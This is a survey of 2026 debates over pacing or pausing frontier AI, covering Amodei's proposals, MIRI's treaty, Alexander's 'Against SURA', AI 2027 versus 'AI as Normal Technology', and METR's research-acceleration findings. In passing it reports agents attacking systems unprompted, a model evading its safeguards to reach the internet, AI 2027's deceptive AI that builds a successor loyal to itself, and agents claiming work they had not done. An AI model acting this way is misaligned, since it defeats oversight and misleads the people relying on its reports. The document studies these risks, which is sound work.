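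The Next Web reports that Coxon also thought private companies should not decide alone whether to develop such capabilities. This objection doesn't depend on the estimates above, because someone could believe that Anthropic lowers the risk of extinction and still think it has no right to take that gamble on everyone's behalf.

Coxon also urged other researchers not to use "it's happening anyway" as a reason to keep their heads down. OpenAI's founders had used that reasoning when they set out to reach AGI before Google, and Anthropic's founders used it again after leaving OpenAI. In both cases, people who wanted a safer developer added another competitor. Whether AI is coming anyway depends partly on how many of the people able to build it are willing to continue. One resignation hardly changes that number, and a researcher who leaves alone may be replaced by someone less worried.

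## Pacing, a negotiated halt or stopping alone

In July 2026, two months before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its 1,386 signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Amodei. They wrote that the companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They added that industry and governments might need more time, but that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

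The signatories asked for a way to slow AI development without saying when it should be used, so people who wanted to slow down at once could sign alongside people who only wanted the option. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that the world was in "a deadly race" and that nobody was willing to stop unilaterally. Ilya Sutskever, who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, thought pacing would work only if it was international, and that doing it badly could make things worse. Anthropic had taken a similar position in June. According to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development if society struggles* (2026), the company wanted developers to establish a way to slow down or pause, but warned that slowing alone could backfire if less cautious developers carried on.

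### Amodei's case for pacing

By September, Amodei wanted companies to slow down, not just prepare to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for them to keep training new models but take enough time to make each one safe, and to let outsiders confirm that they had done so.

He gave two reasons for changing course. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He was also alarmed by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems without being asked to. The damage was small, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned and more capable swarm could take over the entire internet by hijacking computers, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars.

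Amodei proposed three steps, which governments and companies need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination is legally difficult, so governments would have to support it.
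3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

The evaluators matter for the later steps too, because a company is more likely to slow down if it can tell whether its rivals have. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors that bank regulators place inside banks.

He still thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023. The models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so using them to study the dangers of advanced AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong. He believed researchers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them even another year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability.

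This is Nora Belrose's 2023 argument that researchers need strong models to study, now used to support slowing down because such models exist. It is a good reason to prefer a year of alignment research in 2026 to one in 2023, but a weaker reason to have opposed any pause in 2023, since governments could have used the time to set up regulators, which doesn't require a capable model. The argument also has no obvious stopping point, because if AI keeps improving, somebody in 2028 could say that the models of 2026 were too primitive to learn much from.

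### The measures of 30 November

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that no particular incident prompted the delay. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from developing more capable models to safety work, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

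Anthropic will also experiment with a speed limit. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model in research meant to make future models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Amodei wanted the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days initially, which a qualified agency could extend. The purpose is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each AI builds the next without people intervening or understanding what it has done.

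Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published proposals the same day. They wanted shared safety standards and a limit, which would change over time, on how far AI could exceed human intelligence. Unlike a waiting period, this limit would restrict how capable AI becomes as well as how quickly it gets there. It would require a way to measure intelligence well above the human level. OpenAI had already delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around its safeguards and gained access to the internet.

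*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates how much time Anthropic's measures would gain. Eli Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose worked example Li Gan used in his models. The table gives Lifland's median estimates for the two waiting periods.

| Waiting period | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
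|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

By contrast, putting off one training run by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks his model slightly underestimates this. Research continues in the meantime, so the run can start later with better methods. A waiting period does more because it applies again to each new model that could help build the next. The estimates are very uncertain. For the longer wait, Lifland assumed a start in January 2027 and coverage of every small improvement, which he called generous.

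If the estimates are roughly right, Anthropic's measures would provide only a tiny part of the extra year or two Amodei hoped for. Even the waiting period he wants governments to impose would provide less than half a year unless the agency extended it. Lifland still welcomed the 14-day wait, partly because it lets a company practise this kind of pacing.

Amodei also wanted governments to block the training or deployment of models that passed certain capability thresholds without corresponding improvements in safety and security. This resembles the promise that Anthropic withdrew from its responsible scaling policy in February, except that a law would also bind Anthropic's rivals. That difference is consistent with the reason Anthropic gave for withdrawing the promise.

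In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Lifland's colleague Alek Westover (2026) argues that requiring companies to convince auditors that a model is safe, and to halt if they fail, is the wrong way to slow AI down at present. He compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than you think. A company can also add to the danger without deploying anything, for example if thieves steal its research. Above all, nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a very capable model is safe. Auditors would therefore have to rely on disputed judgements while companies pressed them to approve models, and dangerous development could continue with official approval. Lifland prefers to cap the computing power that companies devote to AI research, which wouldn't require anyone to judge whether a particular model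 was dangerous.

### A halt by treaty

Lifland's larger disagreement with Amodei is about how much safety work remains. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. In his view, researchers are more than a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even if AI speeds up their work. America's lead over China is far too short, so he thinks most of those years would have to come from an international agreement.

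Lifland therefore wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the offer is serious. He would then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. The AI Futures Project calls its own version of such a deal Plan A. If China seems determined to race regardless, he would fall back on Plan B, which means resuming development as slowly as possible without losing to China, while trying to slow China down.

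He would accept another deal, Plan S, a draft treaty by researchers at MIRI titled *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The United States and China would lead a coalition that capped the computing power used to train AI and banned research that brought superintelligence closer or made the treaty harder to verify. Since the members would not trust each other, they would track AI chips and check how they were used. People could keep using existing AI. The researchers thought the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but acknowledged that the political will did not exist.

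Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead MIRI together, think nothing short of a halt would help. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which they co-wrote, predicts human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods, but says a sufficiently aggressive policy response could still prevent this. On this view, a 90-day wait between models would delay the disaster by some months, and a careful company is about as dangerous as a careless one.

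Joe Carlsmith's essay on restraining AI development supports parts of both plans. Carlsmith argues that safety work takes time, even if AI does most of it. In his view, anyone who thinks humanity might need to slow down to survive, but refuses to prepare for it, has in effect decided to die in the scenarios where slowing down is necessary. He considers this a strong reason to build the ability to slow down, which the July signatories also asked for. He is less sure about using that ability, especially between countries.

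Governments have one big advantage in enforcing an agreement, because frontier AI needs many chips from a very specific supply chain. Algorithmic progress is much harder to police. As algorithms improve, any chips that escape the controls become more dangerous, so an agreement may weaken the longer it lasts.

Carlsmith also distinguishes an agreement that only stops progress from one that later approves further steps. Approval is harder to organise internationally, because inspectors from several countries would probably have to see the algorithms and other secrets of the models they were judging. A global halt may therefore be easier to run than global pacing, even though countries would have to give up more. The problem of approval would return once members wanted to end the halt. He also worries that international restraint could concentrate power, hand an advantage to authoritarian governments,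 provoke a political backlash or build up an overhang.

In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz lists the most common objections to the plan, including that America would never agree to it and that China never would. Some critics thought the plan was still too fast, others far too slow.

### Alexander's case against stopping alone

If governments don't agree to a halt, a worried company could still stop by itself. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026), published on 31 October, argues against this idea. SURA is Alexander's abbreviation for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", the view that companies and countries that take alignment seriously must stop even if they expect the race to continue without them, and that employees of those companies, including those who work on alignment, should resign.

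Alexander grouped the alternatives into two plans. Plan A is a global pause, which he hopes would last for decades. Plan C applies if nobody can arrange one. The leading companies that take alignment seriously would agree to pause together for as long as their joint lead over the next developer allowed. They would spend that time on alignment, which he calls burning the lead. Just before their rivals caught up, they would release a superintelligence they hoped was aligned. Vitalik Buterin's *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) restates Plan C as a race followed by a pause, safety work and release at the last possible moment. Plan C is essentially the surgical pause that Alexander described in 2023.

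Alexander called Plan C dangerous but thought it was hard to find a better plan for a world without a global pause. Waiting until the last moment would let researchers study AI on the brink of superintelligence. The plan needs careful companies to have the longest possible lead and the best possible alignment teams, so it becomes weaker if those companies stop and those teams resign. Alexander wanted people to work as hard as they could for a global pause while keeping Plan C as a backup. In his view, SURA gave up the backup for little or no increase in the chance of a global pause.

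The economics blogger Nicholas Decker reaches the same conclusion from a much milder threat model in *Three Points About AI Safety* (2026). He sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years. He mainly fears an AI that evades monitoring for long enough to cause a disaster, for example with biological weapons. Companies can reduce that danger by spending more on monitoring or by waiting when something looks risky, but he argues that they can do this only if they are ahead. If they stopped, less careful companies would catch up. Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent.

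### The replies of Mowshowitz and Irving

In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Alexander that a global pause probably won't happen, and that much of humanity's chance of survival therefore depends on what people do without one. He calls this Alexander's strongest point, but doesn't think it follows that any particular person should work on preparing for a world without a pause. He argues that the world as a whole should prepare for both outcomes, and that some people can contribute by campaigning for companies to stop.

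Mowshowitz also denied that people had to choose between the plans as often as Alexander claimed. Alarming the public helps a global pause more than it helps Plan C, but it can help both. Companies that race use up time that everyone could have spent on safety, and employees who publicly resign draw attention to the danger. Mowshowitz therefore expected reasonable versions of SURA to improve even Plan C's prospects, although he wasn't certain and thought extreme versions could do harm.

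Coxon's resignation offers some support for the claim about publicity, since it led senior colleagues at Anthropic to say openly how worried they were. Amodei called for pacing in the same month, but he attributed his change of mind to faster progress and the agents' attacks.

Geoffrey Irving, an alignment researcher, complained that Alexander had chosen a weak version of stopping alone. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a company that announces it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability experiments too. The company moves the affected staff to alignment and to improving existing products, and resumes training if its pause does not lead others to pause.

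Such a company could begin without waiting for others. It could define the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, which is much easier than writing a definition that suits every developer, and then work with others to strengthen it. Irving also disputed that a company would find it easier to promise a conditional pause than simply to pause. A conditional promise requires managers to act on ambiguous evidence about what their rivals are doing and why, and he thinks companies rarely act on such evidence.

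That problem affects Irving's plan as well, because before resuming, his company has to decide whether its rivals have really stopped too. But it makes that uncertain judgment after it has stopped, when rivals and governments have already had a chance to respond. A company that waits for clear evidence before stopping may never give them that chance.

### Stopping as a gamble on other people

The choice can be modeled as a game between a careful company in the lead and its rivals. The leader doesn't know whether its rivals would also stop if it stopped. Each percentage is an invented figure for the risk of catastrophe.

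| What the leader does | Rivals would follow | Rivals would keep going |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps building, then burns its lead | 30% | 30% |
| Stops for good | 10% | 40% |
| Stops, but resumes if nobody follows | 10% | 33% |

The first row is the same in both columns because rivals have nothing to follow if the leader doesn't stop. Let *q* be the chance that they would follow if it did. Stopping for good gives an average risk of (40 − 30*q*)%, which is lower than the 30% risk of not stopping only if *q* is above about 33%. Irving's conditional pause gives an average risk of (33 − 23*q*)%, so *q* only has to be above about 13%. A company that puts *q* at 20% should therefore reject SURA and accept Irving's plan.

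The table assumes that both kinds of stop are equally likely to change what rivals do, which may be wrong in either direction. A rival that wants to win no longer has to compete with a company that has stopped for good, while it gets only a head start on one that will come back. That favours the conditional pause. However, rivals might wait for a temporary pause to end, and governments might take a permanent stop more seriously. If a permanent stop had a 40% chance of succeeding and a temporary one only 10%, the average risk would be 28% with the permanent stop and about 31% with the temporary one, so stopping for good would be the better choice.

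Someone with Yudkowsky and Soares's threat model would use very different numbers. They might put the risk at 95% if the leader keeps building, 96% if it stops and nobody follows, and 30% if everyone stops. Stopping for good is then worthwhile if the chance that others follow is more than one in 66, or about 1.5%. They can agree with Alexander that a stop would probably fail and still recommend it, because continuing to build offers so little chance of safety.

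Alexander's later defence relies on the same assumption about the backup. In *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Pace (2026) quotes him as saying that he would like every country to give up nuclear weapons by treaty, but that no country should give up all of its own while its enemies keep theirs. This comparison works if a careful company's AI would protect people from a careless one's. Pace answers with a story in which one country threatens to cause human extinction, and a second races to acquire enough weapons to do the same, hoping to stop the first from using that threat. In his story, the second arsenal adds another risk of extinction.

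### What would decide between the plans

The choice between pacing, a negotiated halt and stopping alone depends mainly on how many years of safety work remain, how long a lead the front-runner has, whether one company stopping would lead others to follow, and whether China would agree to a deal.

Amodei and Lifland disagree most clearly about how much safety work is needed. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, while Lifland thinks that making it very small would take many years. Both claims can be true, because a large reduction can still leave substantial risk. But Amodei also wrote that the right choices could make the risk very small, and Lifland takes him to mean that America could do this mostly by slowing down at home. Neither has named a research result that should change his mind. They could fairly easily name one, for example by agreeing on what Anthropic's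 enlarged alignment effort should achieve within a year if Amodei is right.

Plan C can succeed only if the lead lasts at least as long as the safety work. Alexander used leads of two and six months as examples. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) argues that Anthropic's lead is likely to be less than one month. A shorter lead weakens the backup, so the leader gives up less by stopping. If the leader in the table could reduce the risk only to 39% by using up its lead on safety work, it would do better to stop for good whenever the chance of others following was more than one in 30.

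The United States has more time than any one company, but probably less than Lifland thinks is needed. Gan estimates that a six-month lead would last about a year if the leader halted, which roughly covers the shorter end of Amodei's one to two years. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back, such as chip controls. Mowshowitz also supports three bills that Amodei favours for this purpose.

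There is little evidence on whether other companies would follow if one stopped, since no leading company has tried it. OpenAI's delay in September followed a failure of its own safeguards, and Anthropic gave different reasons for its delay two months later. Anthropic also kept doing research, so its rivals have no halt to follow. The July statement suggests that many people inside the companies would welcome a joint slowdown, which gives some reason to expect a response. Yet Gao's comment implies that each company is waiting for the others. A leading company could test directly whether others would follow by pausing conditionally for a few months, and if the pause failed, the company would lose less than it would from a permanent stop.

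The argument about China often confuses a joint pause with a unilateral one. In Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an imaginary opponent keeps objecting that China would race ahead while America paused, although the supporter is proposing that both countries pause. The supporter says the more serious worries are that China might refuse, or might agree and then secretly cheat. A refusal would become apparent during negotiations, but cheating is harder to detect, particularly in algorithms research, and a treaty could appear to work for years while one side prepared to leave it.

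Lifland and Irving both propose starting with a stop that doesn't depend on anyone else's consent, using it to seek a wider agreement, and going back to building if that fails. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but his objection that authoritarian states must not build AI first applies much more strongly to a permanent halt by one side than to a short one with a stated condition for ending it.

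## AI 2027 and AI as normal technology

Eli Lifland wants companies to pause AI development as soon as possible because he expects AI to take over AI research very soon. He had already helped describe how this might happen in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario published on 3 April. Twelve days later Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) through the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They expected AI to change the world gradually and under human control, roughly as electricity and the internet did.

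### How control is lost in AI 2027

The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which trains its AI mainly to do AI research, so that each generation speeds up the development of the next. In early 2026, OpenBrain's agents speed up its progress on algorithms by 50%. By March 2027, it is running about 200,000 copies of a superhuman programmer, but progress is only four times as fast as normal because experiments still require chips and good judgment about which ones to run. The next AI is also better than people at choosing experiments, and by September it makes about a year of progress every week.

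In AI 2027, a fictional company called OpenBrain rewards its AI for succeeding at hard tasks and for appearing well behaved. The AI learns to do both without becoming reliably honest. The staff use older models to watch newer ones and can no longer follow most of the research. Signs of deception appear but are ambiguous, and a Chinese company that stole an earlier model is only about two months behind. A committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to continue. In one ending, it continues, and the AI designs a successor that is loyal to the AI and kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, the committee slows down and switches to AI whose reasoning people can read. Humanity survives, but the committee ends up with enormous power.

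In the 2026 AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland said the team wanted the scenario to be as plausible as such a detailed story could be. The scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when the team began writing. A missed date is therefore stronger evidence against that forecast than against the mechanism the scenario describes.

If the mechanism is right, a handful of developers will make the important decisions over a few months, which is a reason to slow those developers down or get them to coordinate before AI automates research.

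### Why Narayanan and Kapoor expected slower change

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between the invention of a method, the development of products that use it, and adoption. Slides by Narayanan, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, give an example of each stage. Language models are an invention, and an AI code editor is a product built on them. In early adoption, individuals use such products to make simple apps. In the last stage, adaptation, people change how they do things to suit the technology. Narayanan's example is software tailored to each user.

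Every stage takes time. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they redesigned their buildings and work around it, which took decades. Adopters in medicine and other risky fields also have reason to be careful. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its developer's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. They also warn against measuring adoption by the number of users. About 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

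"AI as Normal Technology" bases its approach to control on the distinction between a model and its use. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether the email is for marketing or fraud, so the paper would place the main defences elsewhere, such as in email filters. It proposes handling a misaligned AI partly as engineers handle other unreliable systems, by restricting its permissions, monitoring it and building in ways to shut it off. This requires competent organisations and regulators as well as a well-trained model.

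*AI as Normal Technology* therefore recommends resilience, which is society's ability to absorb failures and recover from them. It opposes keeping powerful AI in a few hands, because that concentrates power and creates single points of failure. A critical reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, summarises the paper as arguing that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things worse if AI turned out to be normal.

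In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project rejected six claims from *AI as Normal Technology*, including that advanced AI would spread slowly, that progress has strict speed limits, and that control without alignment is enough. The claim about control matters most for policy. Permissions and monitoring work against an AI that is weaker than its overseers or about as clever, but the two sides disagree about whether they would keep working against one that is much cleverer.

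### The joint statement of November 2025

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, held a two-day workshop at which people from both sides looked for strong disagreements about the near future. They failed to find any, to their surprise. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher who had attended, then drafted a statement, and Narayanan, Kapoor, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen revised it until it represented their views. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025), in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, agreed on eleven points:

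1. AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists. By this they meant systems that can do virtually everything people can, as well as top humans but faster and more cheaply.
2. Strong AGI would not be normal if people built and deployed it within the next decade.
3. AI will probably soon match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks.
4. AI may still fail at everyday tasks in 2029, and strong AGI may not arrive this decade.
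5. AI will matter at least as much as the internet.
6. Alignment is unsolved, and nobody should rely on it as the last line of defence.
7. Current AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems.
8. Developers should be more transparent, independent auditors should test their models, and whistleblowers need stronger protection.
9. Governments need the expertise to follow what the industry is doing.
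10. The spread of AI through the economy is generally good.
11. Rapid self-improvement in secret would be dangerous, and governments should watch for it.

The list omits slowing AI down, the policy on which their scenarios most clearly conflict. Much of what it includes would be useful in either scenario. For example, outside auditors could detect a secret intelligence explosion, and could also find ordinary faults in a hospital's software.

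Their main remaining disagreement was about what limits progress. AI 2027 predicted that AI progress would speed up dramatically once AI fully automated AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor thought a company couldn't develop strong AGI in a laboratory, because an AI would have to learn from use in the real world, which takes time. They conceded that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if anyone achieved recursive self-improvement.

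They also disagreed about how much benchmarks reveal. Both sides accepted that a model can do much better on a test than at a job. Lifland and his colleagues still treated tests of research engineering as important evidence of how soon AI would automate research, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. AI 2027 also predicted that every method of control except alignment would fail as AI became increasingly superhuman.

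Two months before the statement, Narayanan and Kapoor explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* why a middle ground between the two views was hard to find. The statement is consistent with this, because the two sides mostly agreed about what would happen before strong AGI, and their accounts differ mostly about what happens as AI approaches it.

In their statement, the two groups agreed, despite their opposite views of AI, that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) already describes AI as solving extremely complex open problems in mathematics "at a remarkable clip". Mathematics is only one field, and a person often chooses the problem. Still, the shared forecast was too cautious, so agreement between opponents doesn't guarantee that a prediction is accurate.

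### The AI Futures Project changes its dates

The AI Futures Project has published its forecasts often enough that outsiders can see how they have changed. The dates in the table are for different milestones, so they are not directly comparable. An "automated coder" is an AI so useful for programming that a company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using it. A "superhuman AI researcher" meets a higher bar, since a company would choose such AIs over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

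| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Strong AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | Strong AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The forecasts first moved later because progress was slower than in the scenario. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that quantitative measures were advancing at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In the scenario, AI goes from automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after the scenario's publication. At 65% of the pace, this takeoff would come about 32 to 51 months after publication, between late 2027 and mid-2029.

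Then programming agents improved faster than expected. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August the team thought AI was advancing at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) also included a simple extrapolation. Kokotajlo guessed that AI already made programmers twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain would have to grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. That gives May 2028, six months later than his overall median at the time.

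The largest change came in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed down. In August, Lifland had put even the easier milestone in 2030. The group's main new evidence was a report by METR.

### How much faster AI research has become

METR examined research at Anthropic for 11 weeks, using internal performance data, staff surveys and interviews with about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Extra computing power did not explain the change, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

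Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which is roughly 2 to the power of 0.8. That would put the AI-driven speed-up five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its responsible scaling policy. Anthropic had said only that it might do so imminently.

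The estimate is fragile. The acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. If AI caused 80% of that smaller acceleration, it contributed a speed-up of about 1.3 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. Under the AI Futures Project's most aggressive model in August, a speed-up of at least 1.7 times by November had less than a 4% chance. Either something unusual had happened or the model was poor, and the team suspected that the model had at least some faults.

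### What agents still fail to do

Evidence on whole research projects is much less favourable to *AI 2027*. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) took the central questions from two unpublished papers on AI. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 six days on each question, with $3,000 of model access and further credit for experiments. The original papers' authors then graded the results as if reviewing them for a conference.

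The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers were clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and tested ideas on tiny or artificial datasets. When AI reviewers pointed out flaws, the agents added caveats instead of changing the design. Both runs ended with more than half of their model budget unspent. Repeating one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results. Two papers are a small sample, the graders knew that an AI had written them, and Kapoor and Narayanan had a thesis to defend.

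Other groups found the same weakness. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Welleck (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, had nine frontier agents write follow-ups to scientific papers. None of the 135 results met the conditions scientists had set, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because the agent claimed work it hadn't done or reported numbers that didn't match its own records. Hall and Myers found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

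The agents do much better on shorter tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI figures showing that agents complete 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours, though OpenAI says people are still central to the work.

AI can speed up research substantially without being able to run a project. If it makes a share *s* of the work instantaneous and the rest takes as long as before, research goes 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast. Making research 1.7 times as fast requires AI to do only 41% of the work this way, but the year of progress per week in *AI 2027* requires about 98%. A reader of *Common Ground* asked what would follow if AI automated 60% to 70% of research while people still supplied the creative ideas. By this formula, progress would be at most 3.3 times as fast. The formula understates the speed-up if experiments that are easy to run can partly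 replace good judgement. The AI Futures Project would need this to be true for progress to be rapid before agents learn to choose their own questions.

### The missing quadrant

On 10 November, the same day the AI Futures Project released its new forecast, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the view of AI as normal technology in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* and announced a research organisation called STABL. They charted attitudes to AI by how seriously people take its power to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles to its effects. They argued that many AI executives take only the first seriously, as do some of the industry's strongest critics, who concentrate on slowing AI down. Defenders of existing institutions take only the second seriously, while STABL aims to take both seriously.

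Narayanan and Kapoor still expect human and organisational change to set the pace, and treat alignment as one defence among many, with resilience the most neglected. But their emphasis has changed. They once said they discussed recursive self-improvement little because they doubted it would lead to superintelligence. Measuring progress towards recursive self-improvement is now first on STABL's research agenda, partly to get early warning. They also want to remove some of the obstacles they had cited as reasons for slow change. If clinical trials delay new drugs, for example, they want to know whether testing can safely be made faster.

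They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. There is good evidence for a gap but weaker evidence that it is growing, because Kirgis and colleagues had tested only two projects by then and had no earlier round of tests to compare them with.

### What would separate the two accounts

Capabilities have improved faster in 2026 than even people expecting rapid progress had forecast. In January, Cotra's median forecast was that by the end of the year models would complete half of the software tasks that take a skilled person 24 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported that by March the estimated length of task that models could complete half the time had already risen from about five hours to about twelve. The test was nearly saturated, so the true figure could have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours.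 Eight months later, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that METR was finding this progress harder to measure.

The economic evidence fits the normal-technology account better, but it doesn't count for much against *AI 2027*, because both sides expected the economy to look fairly ordinary before strong AGI. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* calculates that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026. That is very fast adoption, but revenue measures what customers pay for AI, not how far they have reorganised their work, and AI had shown no obvious effect on the growth of world output by 2025.

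The two accounts differ more clearly on these observations:

| Observation | *AI 2027* | Normal technology |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended research by agents | Catches up with engineering soon | Lags well behind |
| Speed of AI research as automation spreads | Keeps accelerating | Runs into the next bottleneck |
| Use of strong AI once it exists | Spreads rapidly | Waits for organisations to change |
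| Permissions and monitoring around stronger AI | Eventually fail | Can keep working if institutions improve them |

It might be too late to choose a policy by the time anyone observed the last two. The first two are visible earlier, though the companies hold the best data on the second.

According to a comment on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan said he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026. The comment doesn't specify how reliable the assistant would have to be, which matters because both sides expected AI to handle many errands but sometimes fail badly at simple ones.

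In November 2025 both sides said they were working together on measures that would distinguish between their two futures. One such measure could come from repeating the shadow evaluations, preferably with more papers and graders who don't know which papers AI wrote. An AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers should pass easily. If agents still fail at the end of 2027, and nobody has deliberately slowed development, the AI Futures Project's latest forecast will look wrong. If they pass, Narayanan and Kapoor could still argue that the outside world will limit what such an AI can do, but they have already said they are more likely to be mistaken in this case.

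## What an adversarial collaboration on AI risk found

The two sides in the dispute over *AI 2027* agreed in 2025 to look for measures that would show which of them was right. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict events, had organised a similar search two years earlier. It asked people who disagreed about the risk of an AI catastrophe to work together to find events that would change their minds, a kind of joint study known as an adversarial collaboration.

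### The 2022 tournament

The study grew out of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The tournament had 169 participants, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Some were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or climate change, and others were superforecasters, generalists with an excellent record of predicting near-term events. The institute rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments.

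The two groups persuaded each other very little. The median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Yet the two groups often agreed about how AI would develop over the next few years.

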